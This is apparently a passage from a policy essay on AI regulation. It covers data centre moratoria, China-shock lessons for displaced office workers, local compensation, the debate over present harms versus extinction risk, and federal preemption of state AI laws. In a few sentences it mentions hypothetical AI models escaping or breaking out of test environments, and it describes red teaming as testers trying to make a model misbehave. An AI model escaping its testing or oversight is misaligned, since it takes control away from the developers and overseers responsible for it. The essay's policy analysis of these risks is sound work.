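Most data centres don't need a federal permit, so states and localities still make most decisions about them, even after a federal law of December 2026 that speeds up permits. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that by early November researchers had counted more than 300 local moratoria on data centres in force across 45 states. The moratoria usually last a year, and councils often say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy. The researchers recorded 73 new moratoria in June but only 28 in September.

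New York went further in July, when its governor ordered the first statewide pause, which applies to new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes plans to make developers contribute to grid upgrades. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in early December. State politicians have also become less willing to offer incentives for data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts new or larger incentives in about 11% of recent bills, compared with 32% in the previous year's review.

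A local moratorium on data centres can keep noise away and protect a county's water supply. It does much less to hold down electricity bills, because a data centre in the next county raises the price across the same grid. A county that refuses a data centre may therefore pay more for power and get none of the tax revenue. Limiting these increases requires rules from the state or the grid operator.

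Data centres come much closer than this section's other case to passing the four questions about intermediate harms. Some of the damage is real, AI is partly responsible, and charging companies for the capacity they need costs society little, because it mainly changes who pays. Such a charge protects households from the first bill, whatever happens later. Exit fees are most useful if AI disappoints and data centres close, which the pointlessness argument leaves out. Most of these measures are ordinary utility and planning law, though, and similar rules could apply to an aluminium smelter. A ban on new data centres is closer to AI regulation, because it limits the supply of computing power.

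### When a place loses its main work

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the "China shock" in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose factories made goods that China was starting to export with those whose factories didn't. American imports might have changed for domestic reasons, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part caused by China's growing strength.

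Between 1990 and 2007, each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age adults employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points, or about 600 jobs in an area with 100,000 such adults. The imports accounted for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period. Autor and his colleagues later estimated that growth in Chinese imports eliminated between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing.

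The growth in imports levelled off around 2010, but employment rates in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019. Later research found that the number of jobs there had recovered by then, largely because young people, immigrants and graduates had taken work in services such as health care and retail, often at low pay. Most of the former factory workers had neither moved into those jobs nor left the area. A place can therefore regain the jobs it lost without many of the people who were harmed recovering.

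Comparing places this way can't reveal benefits that reach all of them, such as cheaper goods. Kinder accepts that trade was good for American consumers overall. She estimates that the country lost about 8 million manufacturing jobs to trade and automation over three decades and added more than five times as many jobs elsewhere in the economy. She argues that these totals hid a disaster in the places that lost the manufacturing jobs, where people became addicted to opioids, families broke up and men stopped looking for work. Trade probably made each of these problems worse, though it wasn't the only cause of any of them.

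### Why offices are not factories

Kinder warns that a similar collapse in office work could be worse. Professional and managerial work is now the largest category of American jobs. The fall in income could also be steeper. A factory worker who went from $60,000 to a $35,000 warehouse job lost about 42%, while a consultant who goes from $250,000 to a $50,000 service job loses 80%. Many professionals have also spent years and borrowed heavily to qualify.

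Factory towns were also far from the people who made policy, which Kinder thinks helped delay the political response by thirty years. Displaced professionals would live in places like Bethesda, Brooklyn and Berkeley, vote at high rates and know people who write laws, so she expects an immediate and loud response.

Rich cities should also be harder to ruin than a town with one factory, because they have wealth and many industries. But their restaurants and public services depend heavily on high earners, so the damage could spread. The closest match to a factory town may be a smaller city that relies on a call centre or an insurance company's back office. It would also depend on one kind of work, but would lack Brooklyn's wealth and political connections.

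All of this is an analogy rather than a measured effect of AI, and Kinder herself calls it a claim about the future based on a mechanism. The employment evidence so far shows weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but not towns losing their main source of work. That makes it hard to justify restricting AI to protect such towns, but it does justify publishing employment data by county and preparing help that would start automatically if a place lost, say, a tenth of its jobs in a year. If the China shock is any guide, that help should depend on how the people who lost their jobs are faring as well as on the place's total employment.

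### Local vetoes and compensation

If every town can refuse a data centre, the country may end up with too few. The neighbours bear the noise and traffic, while most of the benefit goes to people who live elsewhere. A data centre might be worth $100 million a year to its users and cost its neighbours $5 million. If the town would receive only $2 million in tax, it has good reason to refuse, even though users would lose far more than the neighbours would save. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI's supporters fear New York's pause will encourage restrictions in other states. Others argue that slowing construction would give America's rivals an advantage.

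Compensation can often resolve this. If the company in the example pays the town another $4 million a year, the town comes out $1 million ahead, and the rest of the country still gains more than $90 million. Tax breaks have the opposite effect because they reduce what the public gets in return. Brookings finds that incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with the giant campuses that AI and cloud companies build for themselves. Those companies choose sites mainly for power, land and fibre, so many would probably come without a tax break. The share is much larger, 62%, for centres that rent space to other firms.

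The payment has to reach the people who are harmed. A new county sports hall does little for someone who lives 60 metres from the cooling fans, and households elsewhere on the grid get nothing from a deal between a company and one town. Rural places may also struggle to capture the gains. A researcher quoted by Georgia Tech advises communities to look past the headline offer and check the tax terms, the electricity tariff and who pays for upgrades. Some residents won't accept the noise for any amount of money. A town should be able to refuse for that reason, but the case for a veto is weaker when residents object to a cost the company could pay.

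### What utopia could repair

A very rich society could refund every overcharged electricity customer with interest, silence the data centres, clean up the water and turn the sites back into farmland. It couldn't bring back someone who died of an overdose after a plant closed, or give a new childhood to someone who grew up in a declining town. It could rebuild the town's main street and pay everyone to return, but a person who left at 25 may have a family and friends somewhere else by 50.

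The harms with the best evidence, such as higher electricity bills, are mostly ones that people could be compensated for in a utopia. The collapse of a town is more speculative but harder to reverse. Someone who expects utopia soon therefore has less reason to worry about electricity prices, but still has reason to prepare for towns losing their main source of work.

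## Whether rules for present harms help or hinder protection against catastrophe

Even if harms to children, workers and towns justify rules by themselves, legislators still have to decide what to do first. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, reports that on 21 July 2026 the American House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year. The more of those days a committee spends on chatbots, the fewer it has for models that could help someone build a weapon.

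People who want AI regulated sometimes treat each other as rivals. Some think talk of extinction distracts governments from the people AI is already hurting, while others think a focus on those smaller harms draws attention away from preventing extinction. Other writers think both groups need much the same laws and would do better as allies.

### The complaint that extinction talk is a distraction

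In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. The European campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a fuller case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, where Müller and Spielkamp say that the group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects the usual way of weighing them. That method multiplies the chance of extinction by almost endless future generations, so even a 1% chance outweighs any harm to people alive now. They argue that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a method that always puts its own concern first.

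This objection is fair against people who count trillions of future lives, but weaker against calculations like Jones's, which include only people alive today and still support spending heavily on safety.

Müller and Spielkamp also think the focus on superintelligence suits the industry. They argue that worrying about extinction costs a company nothing and makes it look responsible, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if AI kills everyone. That may be true of speeches and research grants, but a binding limit on training new models would cost an AI company far more than a duty to remind teenagers to take a break.

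Michael Lind objects on different grounds in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). He warns against rushed regulation and argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and national security: "There is no 'one' AI." He concludes that existing laws, with some changes, should be enough, and cites Trump and Khan in support. Khan did write that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books", but the same post called for new efforts alongside enforcement.

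Lind's approach suits a diagnostic program or a chatbot, because regulators already oversee medicine and consumer products. It is harder to apply to a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has used it in any sector. Hacking laws apply once the model breaks into another company's systems, but they don't set rules for how the developer should test it safely.

### The complaint that present harms are a distraction

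Hardly anyone campaigns against child-safety laws on the grounds that they distract from the risk of extinction. But Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, write that many people who fear catastrophe downplay or ignore the harms of existing AI because they consider them trivial by comparison. One example is the Effective Altruism Forum post that called most other uses of money and power "completely useless".

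Suppose a child-safety law would prevent five deaths a year for 30 years, or 150 in all, and a law on dangerous models would lower the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. If passing the first law changes the second law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected number of lives saved changes by 8,000. This would be a gain if the first law made the second more likely to pass, perhaps because parents' groups joined the campaign, and a loss if it made the second less likely to pass.

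These numbers are invented, and Müller and Spielkamp would reject the exercise. But by this arithmetic, someone who mainly fears extinction should care most about how a child-safety law affects the chances of other laws, an effect that comparing the size of the two harms leaves out.

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, think rules for present harms usually help protect against catastrophe. Once a law on present harms exists, they argue, legislators can amend it to deal with new threats instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for regulation from people who would never campaign about privacy or discrimination. Arnold and Toner add that when people focused on present harms feud with those focused on catastrophe, industry lobbyists go unopposed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential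 Risk Factor* (2022) gives another reason to address both together, because the harms of today's AI may make other existential risks worse.

The recruiting argument has some support. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, agreed to sponsor a federal bill with a Republican after Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking skills. The argument about amendments has less support, at least in California. Legislators there followed their first chatbot law with a stricter one and dealt with dangerous models separately.

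### What headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the distraction claim, and it studied the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

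Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average rating.

| What people rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
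| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the change could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points, which didn't recur in the third and largest study. People in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

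Frightening headlines probably don't make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. But committees have limited time for hearings, so attention to one risk can displace attention to another even when individuals worry about both. Participants in the experiments also gave their ratings just after reading a few headlines, which is quite unlike being exposed to years of news coverage or lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle whether it affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

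### Money and legislators' time

Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research. They add that its fellowship programme placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that people working on present harms lost funding or policymakers' attention because of it, since donors who fear extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic research.

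*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem for the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush to build AI then made people more afraid. The paper still accepts that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation.

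Recent federal action doesn't suggest that concern about extinction has displaced efforts to protect children. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, makes seven recommendations about protecting children and one about the dangers of the most advanced models, which is that security agencies should be able to understand them. The House passed the KIDS Act in June. But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one on audits and incident reports for advanced AI.

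Bills about children are popular for their own reasons, and the administration became more worried about advanced models after April, so the popularity of these bills doesn't show that concern about children has crowded out concern about extinction. California's legislature passed a law on the largest AI developers and a law on companion chatbots in the same year, so neither concern crowded out the other there.

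### Tools that could serve both aims

To cooperate, the two camps need laws that are useful to both. Arnold and Toner list several, including audits, incident tracking and more expertise in government. The most detailed federal version of these measures is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft's safety provisions the best federal framework so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good because it overrides too many state laws. Bullock also co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, the plan for governments to build the ability to regulate before they need it.

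**Incident reporting.** Arnold and Toner want a government-funded public system for reporting AI incidents, like the one in aviation, with powers to investigate. It could cover both a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and a model that broke out of its test environment. They note that today's failures may also show how stronger models will fail.

However, whether incident reporting helps with both present harms and catastrophic risks depends on what counts as an incident. In the federal draft, a "critical safety incident" roughly means that a model has been stolen or has behaved in a way that suggests a catastrophic danger, so a chatbot telling a child to hide suicidal thoughts probably wouldn't count. California's chatbot law requires yearly counts of referrals to crisis services, which wouldn't reveal the theft of a model.

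Both camps want outside auditors to check AI companies' work, and both face the problem of who pays them. A new Illinois law lets AI companies hire their own auditors, and Bullock expects those auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The federal draft would have the government license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. These measures would be just as useful for auditing child safety.

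Some tests can also detect both present harms and catastrophic risks. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can reveal both abusive answers and dangerous knowledge. But the audits in the federal draft cover only catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The draft also leaves unclear what happens if an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate, so the company might be free to ignore the finding.

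Liability gives companies a reason to prevent injuries they would have to pay for. The settlements with parents suggest that this works fairly well for chatbots, but it works much less well for the largest disasters. At the usual American value of $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than a tenth of that, so it has too little financial reason to be careful.

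The White House wants to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. That would weaken liability as a safeguard against both present harms and catastrophe, because it could protect a developer whether a pupil used its model to make a deepfake or a terrorist used it to design a virus.

Whistleblower protection is especially valuable against catastrophe because an employee may know about a dangerous model that no customer or regulator has seen. The federal draft would protect only employees who report a violation of federal law. Bullock prefers a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, as *Radical Optionality* recommends. The same wording might protect someone who discovers that a chatbot is making children ill. It would do little about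 lost jobs or higher electricity bills, which usually involve no secret to reveal.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, from $15 million to $100 million, and let it pay experts more than the normal government scale. Someone who can test a model for one dangerous behaviour can often learn to test it for another. Specialists are less interchangeable, since a child psychiatrist can't judge whether a model has designed a working virus. Experts also work on whatever their superiors choose, and Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, who oversees the office, has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

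Adding these tools to a child-safety law does not make it protect against catastrophe. California's chatbot duties begin when a company offers a chatbot to the public. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no young users, so time limits and crisis protocols never apply to it, however dangerous it is. Reports, audits and whistleblower protection can cover that model, but only if the law applies to developing AI as well as selling it. The distinction between developing and selling AI is also central to the dispute over state laws.

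### Whether federal law should override the states

The Trump administration and much of the industry want federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In November 2025, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A company that sells the same model in every state can reasonably complain if it must satisfy 50 different definitions of an incident.

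Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on overriding state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who has long campaigned for children's online safety, negotiated a shorter and narrower moratorium on these laws in 2025, then withdrew her support a day later. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* describes her as the main person who blocked it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that House Republicans considered trying again that November through the annual defence bill.

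Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

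The White House's framework for Congress would stop states from regulating the development of AI, with exceptions for some present harms. States could still use general laws to protect children and consumers, decide where data centres may go, and set rules for their own use of AI. A state could therefore block a data centre because of the noise, but couldn't set safety rules for the models trained there. Congress would also have to make sure that new data centres didn't raise household electricity bills.

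These exceptions mostly protect the people described in the sections on children and communities. States would lose the power they most need to make rules against catastrophe. That might be acceptable if federal rules replaced the state ones, but the framework proposes no equivalent and opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

The Great American AI Act would provide a replacement and, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Trahan's office says laws on AI products already in use would survive, along with general laws on matters such as child sexual abuse material. Bullock expects courts to read the override more broadly. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. If a company can obey a chatbot law only by retraining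 its model, a court might similarly treat that law as a rule on development.

Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law, including a ban on developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. It might also override Idaho's law on chatbots and children. A clearer definition could fix much of this. Bullock worries more that the draft would block future, stronger state laws as AI becomes more dangerous.

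### Child safety as a bargaining chip

In June 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Blackburn was negotiating a package with the White House that would override state AI laws and add child-safety measures. According to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, states would lose the power to regulate AI for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age-verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with digital copies of people.

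None of the three bills offered in return addresses catastrophic risk. If the override was broad enough, parents could have gained a federal law while California lost its safety rules for the largest developers. Someone who cares only about children might accept that bargain, but a broad override could also have removed state chatbot laws.

The Great American AI Act would have made the reverse exchange, offering strong rules against catastrophe but no child-safety provisions, and putting some state child-safety laws at risk. Bullock thinks this made little political sense because it turned child-safety advocates into opponents. People who fear extinction need allies in Congress, so a bill that threatens their allies' main achievement is hard to pass.

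Concern for child safety has also protected other state laws. According to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), no serious attempt to override state laws could advance without measures for children, which gives advocates of those measures a near-veto. Blackburn's withdrawal in 2025 helped preserve all state AI laws. A movement concerned only with extinction would probably have had less influence over Blackburn, a conservative senator from Tennessee.

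Legislators refused the trade in the KIDS Act. Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026) reports that the final version left out any override of state AI laws. The bill passed the House with 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required by the fast procedure it used, so adding an override could easily have defeated it. The bill then stalled in the Senate, partly because senators couldn't agree on whether to add one.

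### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

No federal statute yet overrides state AI laws in general. The leading proposal is now the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its sponsors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes it as narrower than the administration's attempts. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It explicitly keeps state protections for minors, general laws, and rules for the people and companies that use AI.

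In November Trahan proposed going further and making the federal rules a floor. If federal law required an incident report within ten days, a state could still require one within three, but the federal deadline would override a state's 30-day deadline. Other rules would be harder to compare. If one state required a yearly audit and another a detailed public safety plan, somebody would have to decide which was "more protective" than the federal rule.

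A federal minimum that states can exceed is better than a complete override of state law, both for protecting children and for guarding against catastrophe, because states can respond when Congress is slow. However, companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the problem the administration set out to solve.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many bills on AI and data centres from January. But Trump can veto them, and passing a bill over his veto takes two-thirds of each house. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono sees this as an opening for lighter rules. Divided government also gives the White House a reason to offer its trade again,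 since Trump can block the protections Democrats want and they can block the override he wants.

The length of any federal override of state rules would matter as much as its exceptions. Three years is short for a federal law, but if AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a three-year ban on state rules starting that year would be in force long afterwards. If Congress passed child-safety laws in exchange for such a ban and then failed to agree on rules for the most dangerous models, no state could set its own until 2030.
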